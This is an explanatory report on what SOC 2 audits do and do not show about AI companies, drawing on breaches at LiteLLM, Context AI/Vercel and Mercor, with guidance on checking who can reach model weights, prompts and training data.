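*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an internal tool for AI agents in a public code repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

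On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The agents had been using this token to propose code changes. The attacker could use it to change any of the organization's repositories. The attacker soon stole tokens from two more engineers.

Three access failures contributed:

| Failure | Criterion | Could an auditor have found it? |
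|---|---|---|
| Nobody revoked the leaked master key | CC6.2, removing credentials | Only by following up on leaked keys, since tests of new accounts and leavers wouldn't include it |
| An agent tool held the owner's unrestricted token | CC6.3, least privilege | A list of users would show the owner but not the agents |
| Any two engineers could start and approve a release | CC6.3, segregation of duties | LiteLLM relaxed this rule in the week of the attack, after the new report came out |

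Releases had previously needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the old rule might not have stopped the attack, since the owner's token had enough permissions to remove it. Multifactor authentication didn't stop the attack because GitHub issues this kind of token after the second factor and doesn't require it again.

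Users downloaded the October version about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker had mainly looked for keys to AI models.

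The unrevoked key doesn't quite fit any of the three explanations. LiteLLM had a process for revoking leaked keys, but staff only partly followed it. A Type II report would list this as an exception if the tool was in scope and the auditor tested that key. Jensen and Wang call the tool experimental, so management may have left it out of scope.

The new audit may still have been better than the old one. An auditor can't test in September what a company does in October, and the attack took a different route from the one in March. LiteLLM can fairly still list the Type II report as current on its *Data Privacy and Security* page, but customers shouldn't treat it as evidence about the weeks since the audit period ended.

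### Context AI and Vercel

Context AI sells a platform that automates business tasks with AI. Password-stealing malware infected the company in about February 2026, according to the security firm Trend Micro. The attackers then used Context AI's OAuth tokens for Google Workspace to get into Vercel's internal systems. An OAuth token lets an application act in a user's account on another service without the user's password.

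At Vercel, the attackers reached environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys, for a limited number of customers' projects. Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19. It found no sign that the attackers had read secrets marked "sensitive", according to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel later suggested the compromise of Context AI's app could affect hundreds of users at many organizations.

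At Context AI, the relevant SOC 2 criteria are CC6.8, which covers the malware, and CC6.1, which covers the protection of the tokens. At Vercel, they are CC6.3, which covers what a connected application is allowed to do, and CC9.2, which covers the risk of relying on an outside company. A control that let staff connect only approved applications, each with narrow permissions, could have blocked or limited the attack.

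It's unclear which SOC 2 report Context AI held at the time, if any, or who audited it, so no firm conclusion is possible about whether it had reported a control it lacked. The compromised product was a "legacy" one, which gives some support to the scope explanation, because a company can leave an old product out of its report while the product's tokens still give access to customers' accounts.

For Vercel, the second explanation seems the most likely. Its login controls could have worked as described, since someone with a valid token doesn't need to log in. Its customers would also have had trouble seeing the risk in advance, because a SOC 2 report probably wouldn't list an office tool that employees connect to their accounts as a vendor.

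### Mercor and the supposed link to Delve

Mercor confirmed a security incident tied to the March attack on LiteLLM, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. The data allegedly included contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims.

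The documented link between Delve and the Mercor incident is indirect. Delve handled LiteLLM's compliance, and malware in LiteLLM's package led to the incident. Some commentary says that Mercor itself relied on Delve, but this is unconfirmed. The job site aitrainer.work says Mercor had relied on security attestations from Delve. Captain Compliance blames Mercor's trust in "a fraudulent compliance startup" in the full title of *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, but the article ties Delve to LiteLLM's certifications. It is also unclear which SOC 2 report Mercor held, if any.

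Mercor might have learned little from even an excellent report on LiteLLM. Companies that installed the package ran it on their own machines, so the damage it could do depended on their own controls. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed versions of its components, was safe in March. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whichever version was latest.

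PyPI now recommends a "dependency cooldown", a wait of a few days before installing a new release. A three-day wait would have kept out both the March and October versions, since PyPI removed each within about two and a half hours. But a company could satisfy CC6.8 with antivirus software and limits on who may install programs, and still install every new release within minutes of its publication.

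The second explanation, that Mercor had working controls that didn't cover this, is therefore plausible for the arrival of the malware. The amount of data Lapsus$ claims to have taken is harder to excuse. If the claim is true, the stolen credentials gave access to a great deal, and nobody stopped the attackers from taking hundreds of gigabytes. The relevant criteria are CC6.3 and CC6.7, the latter on the movement of data. A customer would want to know whether Mercor had described controls for either, and whether an auditor had tested them.

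### Why breach counts can mislead

These incidents don't show whether companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches than companies without them. A researcher would have to compare the two groups to find out, and a simple comparison could easily give the wrong answer.

Suppose that attackers breach 10% of large companies and 2% of small ones each year. Large companies have more data worth stealing, and more business customers who ask for a report. Say that 80% of companies with reports are large, against 20% of companies without. The breach rates would then be:

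| | With a report | Without a report |
|---|---|---|
| If reports make no difference | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| If having a report halves the risk | 4.2% | 3.6% |

In the first row, SOC 2 has no effect but looks harmful. In the second, it halves the risk for every company that has a report, yet those companies still look slightly worse than companies without one.

A founder who cares about security may both protect the company well and seek a report early, which would make SOC 2 reports look more predictive than they are. Companies that keep good logs detect more of their breaches, so they look less secure than companies that miss theirs. Some companies also seek an audit because of a breach, as LiteLLM did in March. The same problems affect any comparison of companies with and without ISO 27001.

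The right comparison also depends on who is asking. A bank choosing a vendor needs to know whether a report predicts fewer breaches among otherwise similar companies, regardless of whether the audit improved security or careful companies were more likely to get one. A founder deciding whether to spend $50,000 needs to know whether the work itself improves security.

### A study that would settle it

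Cyber insurers are well placed to answer the bank's question. They could record which policyholders have a Type II report, then track those companies' claims for several years. Comparing companies of similar size, industry and amount of sensitive data would remove much of the distortion in the table. Insurers should also record each report's auditor, scope and exceptions, because a report based on a cursory audit of one product may predict much less than one based on a thorough audit of the whole company.

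An experiment could answer the founder's question. An accelerator or a public agency could offer free preparation and a free audit to startups that don't yet have a report, and draw lots to decide which get the offer now and which wait two years. Because the draw is random, the two groups should otherwise be similar, including in how much their founders care about security.

Such an experiment would need a lot of startups if it counted only breaches. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

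*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of companies breached in the two groups. Each group would need about 1,140 startups if the audit cut the share from 4% to 2%, and about 5,300 if it cut the share only to 3%.

Measuring security directly would require a far smaller study. Testers who don't know which startups got the offer could check whether former employees' credentials still work, or count the people and programs that can read each company's most sensitive files. If 40% of startups without the offer and 25% of those with it had at least one former employee's credential that still worked, about 150 startups in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

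The testers would have to examine every system, including those outside the audit. Otherwise a startup could improve its results by moving its worst practices out of scope. The testers should also repeat the tests a year later, since some companies may improve their practices for the audit and then let them slip.

### What a report should still promise

SOC 2 auditors don't promise that a company won't be breached. They give reasonable assurance about a past period, and one forgotten key can be enough for an attacker. TechCrunch writes of LiteLLM that certification doesn't automatically prevent malware, even though SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on software dependencies. Judging every report by whether a breach followed would also punish companies for bad luck and reward careless ones that nobody had attacked yet.

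A SOC 2 report can't guarantee that a company won't be breached, but readers are entitled to expect that the company had the controls it described, that the auditor tested them on real evidence, and that the report includes the failures the auditor found. If LiteLLM's old report described release credentials as tightly restricted during a period when every build step could read them, the report was wrong, whether or not anyone attacked.

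The duty to disclose significant incidents can also help LiteLLM's customers learn what its new report covers. If the report's period includes March 24 but its system description doesn't mention the attack, they should ask whether the release pipeline was in scope. If it was, they should ask why LiteLLM and its auditor thought the attack didn't need to be disclosed.

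## Reading an AI startup's report for access to its models and data

A bank reading Tarnbrook's SOC 2 report needs to find out whether the auditor did the work properly and whether that work covered the systems the bank cares about. The SOC 2 Quality Guild, a community of people who review vendors' security, publishes a rubric for judging the audit work. The Guild says the rubric doesn't cover whether a vendor's controls suit a particular customer, and even a careful, honest report may not mention model weights.

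### A reading order

It makes sense to start with facts that could end the review early, such as which product the report covers. If the bank doesn't use that product, it can stop and ask for the right report. All the excerpts in this table are invented.

| Step | Strong passage (invented) | Weak passage (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor and period | "We examined the controls throughout the period January 1 to June 30, 2026." | "This certificate is valid until June 30, 2027." |
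| 2. Opinion | "In our opinion, in all material respects, the controls operated effectively throughout the period." | "Tarnbrook is fully SOC 2 compliant." |
| 3. Scope | "The system includes the storage bucket that holds every version of the model weights." | "The system includes the cloud infrastructure that supports the platform." |
| 4. Access controls | "The head of infrastructure approves each request to read the weights. Access ends after four hours." | "Only appropriate personnel have access." |
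| 5. Tests | "Inspected approvals for 25 of 180 access grants, selected at random from system logs." | "Inquired of management about the access process." |
| 6. Exceptions and replies | "One of five leavers kept a working key for 19 days. Management revoked it and found no use of it in the logs." | "The auditor noted a minor issue. Management takes security seriously." |
| 7. Time since the period ended | "Since June 30, we have moved training to a new GPU provider." | "We remain committed to security." |

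After checking the audit firm's license and peer review, the reader should note how long a period the report covers and when that period ended. Plante Moran describes six to 12 months as common for a Type II report. A report that covers a single date is Type I. For example, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers one named platform as of August 1, 2025, and the auditor states both the platform and the date in the opening paragraph.

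**Opinion.** The reader should look for the words "except for" in the opinion and check that the opinion, management's assertion and the tests all cover the same categories. The Guild's *SOC 2 Reliability Rubric* lists inconsistent language between sections as one of 11 warning signs. DeepDelver found this inconsistency in Accorp's Type II reports.

**Scope.** A quick first check is to search the system description for "weights", "training", "GPU" and the names of storage services. If none of these terms appear, the weights may be out of scope, which is common because a startup's commitments mostly concern its customers' data. Deloitte's *Reviewing third-party SOC reports* (2025) warns that customers who don't know which of a vendor's services they use can obtain and rely on the wrong report.

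This step also includes checking the list of vendors. Plante Moran notes that a compliance automation platform may count as a subservice organization if the company relies on it to perform controls. If Tarnbrook ran its access reviews entirely through such a platform, the bank could reasonably ask why the report didn't list it.

A useful access control specifies the asset, the person who approves access, and a time limit. If a control limits access to "appropriate personnel," the reader can't tell who has access, even if the auditor's test found no exceptions.

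Plante Moran expects the auditor's description of tests to cover the population, any sampling and the evidence. Even then, a clean sample can't rule out a single improper grant of access. Sean Linton of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group told the Journal of Accountancy that readers should also check whether the controls reflect the risks of the company's industry. A report on a company that trains models should probably include at least one control that wouldn't apply to a payroll processor.

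When a SOC 2 report lists an exception, Deloitte suggests asking whether the auditor tested the company's fix. The reader should also look for a compensating control. Kahn Litwin's *How to review a vendor’s SOC 2 report* treats repeated exceptions as a reason for follow-up questions, so last year's report is worth requesting too. Plante Moran points out that a report with no exceptions isn't automatically better.

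A SOC 2 report doesn't cover the time after its audit period ends. Companies often cover this gap with a bridge letter, in which management lists any material changes since the period ended. Bridge letters typically cover no more than three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is a SOC 2 Bridge Letter?*, and TrustNet notes that they provide no independent assurance. The gap can easily be longer. OpenAI's two latest reports cover January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026, with no break between them, but a customer who reads the newer one on December 5, 2026 has no audit evidence for the past five months. For long gaps, Deloitte recommends monitoring the vendor more closely or getting fresh evidence that the controls still work.

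### Questions about weights, prompts and training data

The procedure above would work for almost any software company. An AI company's customers have further questions, and a typical Type II report answers only some of them:

| Question | Does the report answer it? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the store that holds the weights in scope? | Only if the company included it | The store's name in the system description |
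| How many people and service accounts can read the weights? | Not answered | Reports give the rule for granting access, but rarely a count |
| Is that access permanent or temporary? | Only if the company included it | A control with an expiry time |
| Who can copy the weights out? | Only if the company included it | Limits on outbound transfers, usually under CC6.7 |
| Do the controls cover contractors? | Normally answered, for systems in scope | Tests of joiners and leavers that include contractors |
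| Do they cover the cloud provider's own administrators? | Not answered, if the provider is carved out | The provider's own SOC 2 report |
| Do they cover AI agents? | Only if the company included them | Agents with their own identities in the access review |
| Who can read customers' prompts? | Normally answered, by role | Controls on the customer database and on logs |
| Who can read the training data, and does it include customers' data? | Only if the company included it | Training stores in scope, and a commitment on use |
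| What did the last access review remove? | Not answered | Reports show that a review took place, but rarely its results |

The number of people who could copy the weights is the most informative of these and one of the hardest to get right. At Tarnbrook, 33 people can read a copy of the weights with their own access or a tool's key. Another eight product engineers could copy them by editing the release scripts, for a total of 41. Tarnbrook could honestly report 33 from its access review and miss those eight. At least four programs also need access: the labeling tool, the training software, the release software and the software that runs the model.

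The question also has to cover every copy of the model weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The research organization RAND says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that thieves can use a less secure copy even if the others are comprehensively secured.

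Prompts raise a similar problem. Tarnbrook's report would normally describe who can open the database of customers' contracts, but the text of a contract may also end up in error logs, in support tickets or with the outside model provider that does Tarnbrook's translations. The bank should ask who can read it in each of these places. A promise not to train on customers' data doesn't limit which employees can read that data. OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, for example, gives business customers only the promise about training by default.

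Not every customer needs all ten answers. A bank is mainly concerned about its own contracts, so it should start with prompts and training data. The weights matter more to an investor, or to a customer who paid for a model trained on private documents.

### Further evidence to request

The following evidence would answer most of what the report leaves open:

- **A permissions export.** It should list every person and program that can read each copy of the weights, taken directly from the cloud provider, with the date and the query.
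- **The latest access review.** The lists from before and after it show what the reviewers removed and whether the removals happened.
- **Records for one departed engineer and one departed contractor.** They should include keys as well as logins.
- **Outbound transfer limits on the servers that hold weights,** with an example of an alert that someone investigated.
- **A list of AI agents,** with the identity and permissions each one uses.
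- **A diagram of where prompts go,** including logs and outside model providers, and how long each place keeps them.
- **A summary of the latest penetration test,** with its scope.
- **SOC 2 reports on the vendors that matter,** such as the company that rents out the GPU cluster.

A startup has good reason to hesitate to share some of this, because a list of everyone who can read the weights would help an attacker choose a target. It could instead give counts by role or show the export on a video call.

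The requests should also match the risk. Lazzarotti (2026), in *The Delve Scandal*, bases the effort on the nature and volume of the data the vendor handles, so a company that uses Tarnbrook only to summarize public filings could skip most of the list. If the evidence is poor, the bank can limit the deployment, delay it, or write specific controls into the contract, as the Guild suggests, instead of rejecting Tarnbrook outright. The Guild admits that a customer's leverage depends on how much it spends. Deloitte notes that customers without a contractual right to audit may struggle to do their own checks.

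### How much a clean report should change a reader's mind

Chio, the chief executive of a company that sells vendor risk software, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that knowing a vendor has a SOC 2 report gives a customer almost no evidence about whether the vendor does what the report claims. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows when that is right.

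Call a company "sound" if it really controls access well and "weak" if it doesn't. The reader's belief after seeing a clean report should be:

P(sound | clean) = P(clean | sound) × P(sound) / [P(clean | sound) × P(sound) + P(clean | weak) × P(weak)]

Suppose the reader starts at even odds, and 90% of sound companies get a clean report. These rates, and the others in this example, are illustrative, not measured. If auditors are lax and 80% of weak companies get one too, the result is:

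0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 53%

If auditors are strict and only 20% of weak companies get a clean report, it is:

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

So Chio is nearly right about lax audits, where a clean report moves the reader by three percentage points, and wrong about strict ones. The same rates also show what to make of a report that isn't clean:

| | Belief after a clean report | Belief after a report that isn't clean |
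|---|---|---|
| Lax auditors | 53% | 33% |
| Strict auditors | 82% | 11% |

The report's scope matters as much as the auditor's strictness. If "sound" means that the company protects its model weights, and the report doesn't cover them, careful and careless companies may get clean reports equally often. In that case, a reader who started with a 50% estimate that the company is sound should keep it, however good the auditor was.

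Direct evidence can make up for a lax audit. Suppose 80% of sound companies and 20% of weak ones can produce a short, accurate list of who can read the weights. A reader who put the chance that a company was sound at 53% after its clean report would raise it to 82% after seeing such a list. This calculation assumes that the list and the report are independent, so the reader shouldn't count the list if the company copied it from the dashboard the auditor used.

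### AI developers' claims and the standards that address models

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their SOC 2 coverage in terms of products. Both also advertise other credentials, some of which sound closer to the question of who can reach a model. They differ a good deal in what they cover and who checks them:

| Standard | What it covers | Specific limits on access to weights | Who verifies it |
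|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Controls over the services the company chose | Only those the company writes | A CPA firm |
| RAND's security levels | Protection of weights against five classes of attacker | Yes | Nobody certifies it |
| ISO 42001 | How an organization manages its AI systems | No | A certification body |
| Cloud Security Alliance STAR Level 1 | Cloud security controls | No | The company itself |
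| A developer's safety framework | Safeguards matched to a model's capabilities | Depends on the developer | The developer, unless it brings in an outside reviewer |

RAND based its five security levels on interviews with more than 30 experts and a review of published attacks. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers most professional attackers who make a moderate effort, SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 covers most operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

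A SOC 2 auditor would recognize many of the controls in RAND's SL1 and SL2, including single sign-on, multifactor authentication, least privilege and vendor reviews. But RAND leaves insiders out of the threats considered at SL2. A startup could therefore have a very good SOC 2 report and still be at a level where an engineer can steal the model.

At SL3, RAND sets numeric limits on access to the weights, which the SOC 2 criteria do not. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should have direct access, only on an isolated network. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Nobody should have permanent access, and no outside service should have any. Tarnbrook has only 40 staff, but 41 people could copy its weights, more than twice the SL3 limit. Some of the experts thought access had to be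 restricted to the low tens of people, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

RAND wrote the levels for the largest models, and some parts don't apply to a startup. One of its examples limits a server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, but copying an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which is only 4 gigabytes, would take about 14 months. RAND also sees no value in guarding copies of a model that is already public, so Tarnbrook has to protect only what its own fine-tuning added.

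RAND calls the levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so if a startup says it meets SL3, the reader should ask who tested that. SL5, the highest level, may become a standard. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is working on a version that AI companies could adopt as one.

**ISO 42001** is an international standard for managing AI, with requirements for areas such as policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. OpenAI says its ISO 42001 management system covers its consumer and business products and its models, which is broader than its SOC 2 coverage. Anthropic also holds the certification, and its account of its safety practices describes accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That description is fair if it means that an outsider checked how Anthropic manages AI risk, but it isn't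 evidence about how many people can copy Claude's weights.

OpenAI says the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its products, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment". The Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) shows a questionnaire on cloud controls, with answers of yes, no or not applicable. The answers, which may well be accurate, are OpenAI's own. The Alliance has since published a separate AI Controls Matrix, which, unlike the questionnaire, addresses models. A company that cites the matrix should say whether it assessed itself or had an outsider do the assessment.

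A developer's **safety framework** is a policy that commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in 2023. In 2024, RAND described such policies as voluntary and found that they had not yet set out concrete security measures. Frameworks change often, so a reader should check the current version to see which attackers the developer says it can keep away from the model weights, and whether anyone outside the company has tested that claim.

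A developer that guards its weights perfectly can still leak its knowledge of how to build them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to training techniques and design knowledge. It identifies 44 ways this knowledge can leak, including casual conversations and conference talks, which wouldn't appear in a list of accounts and permissions.
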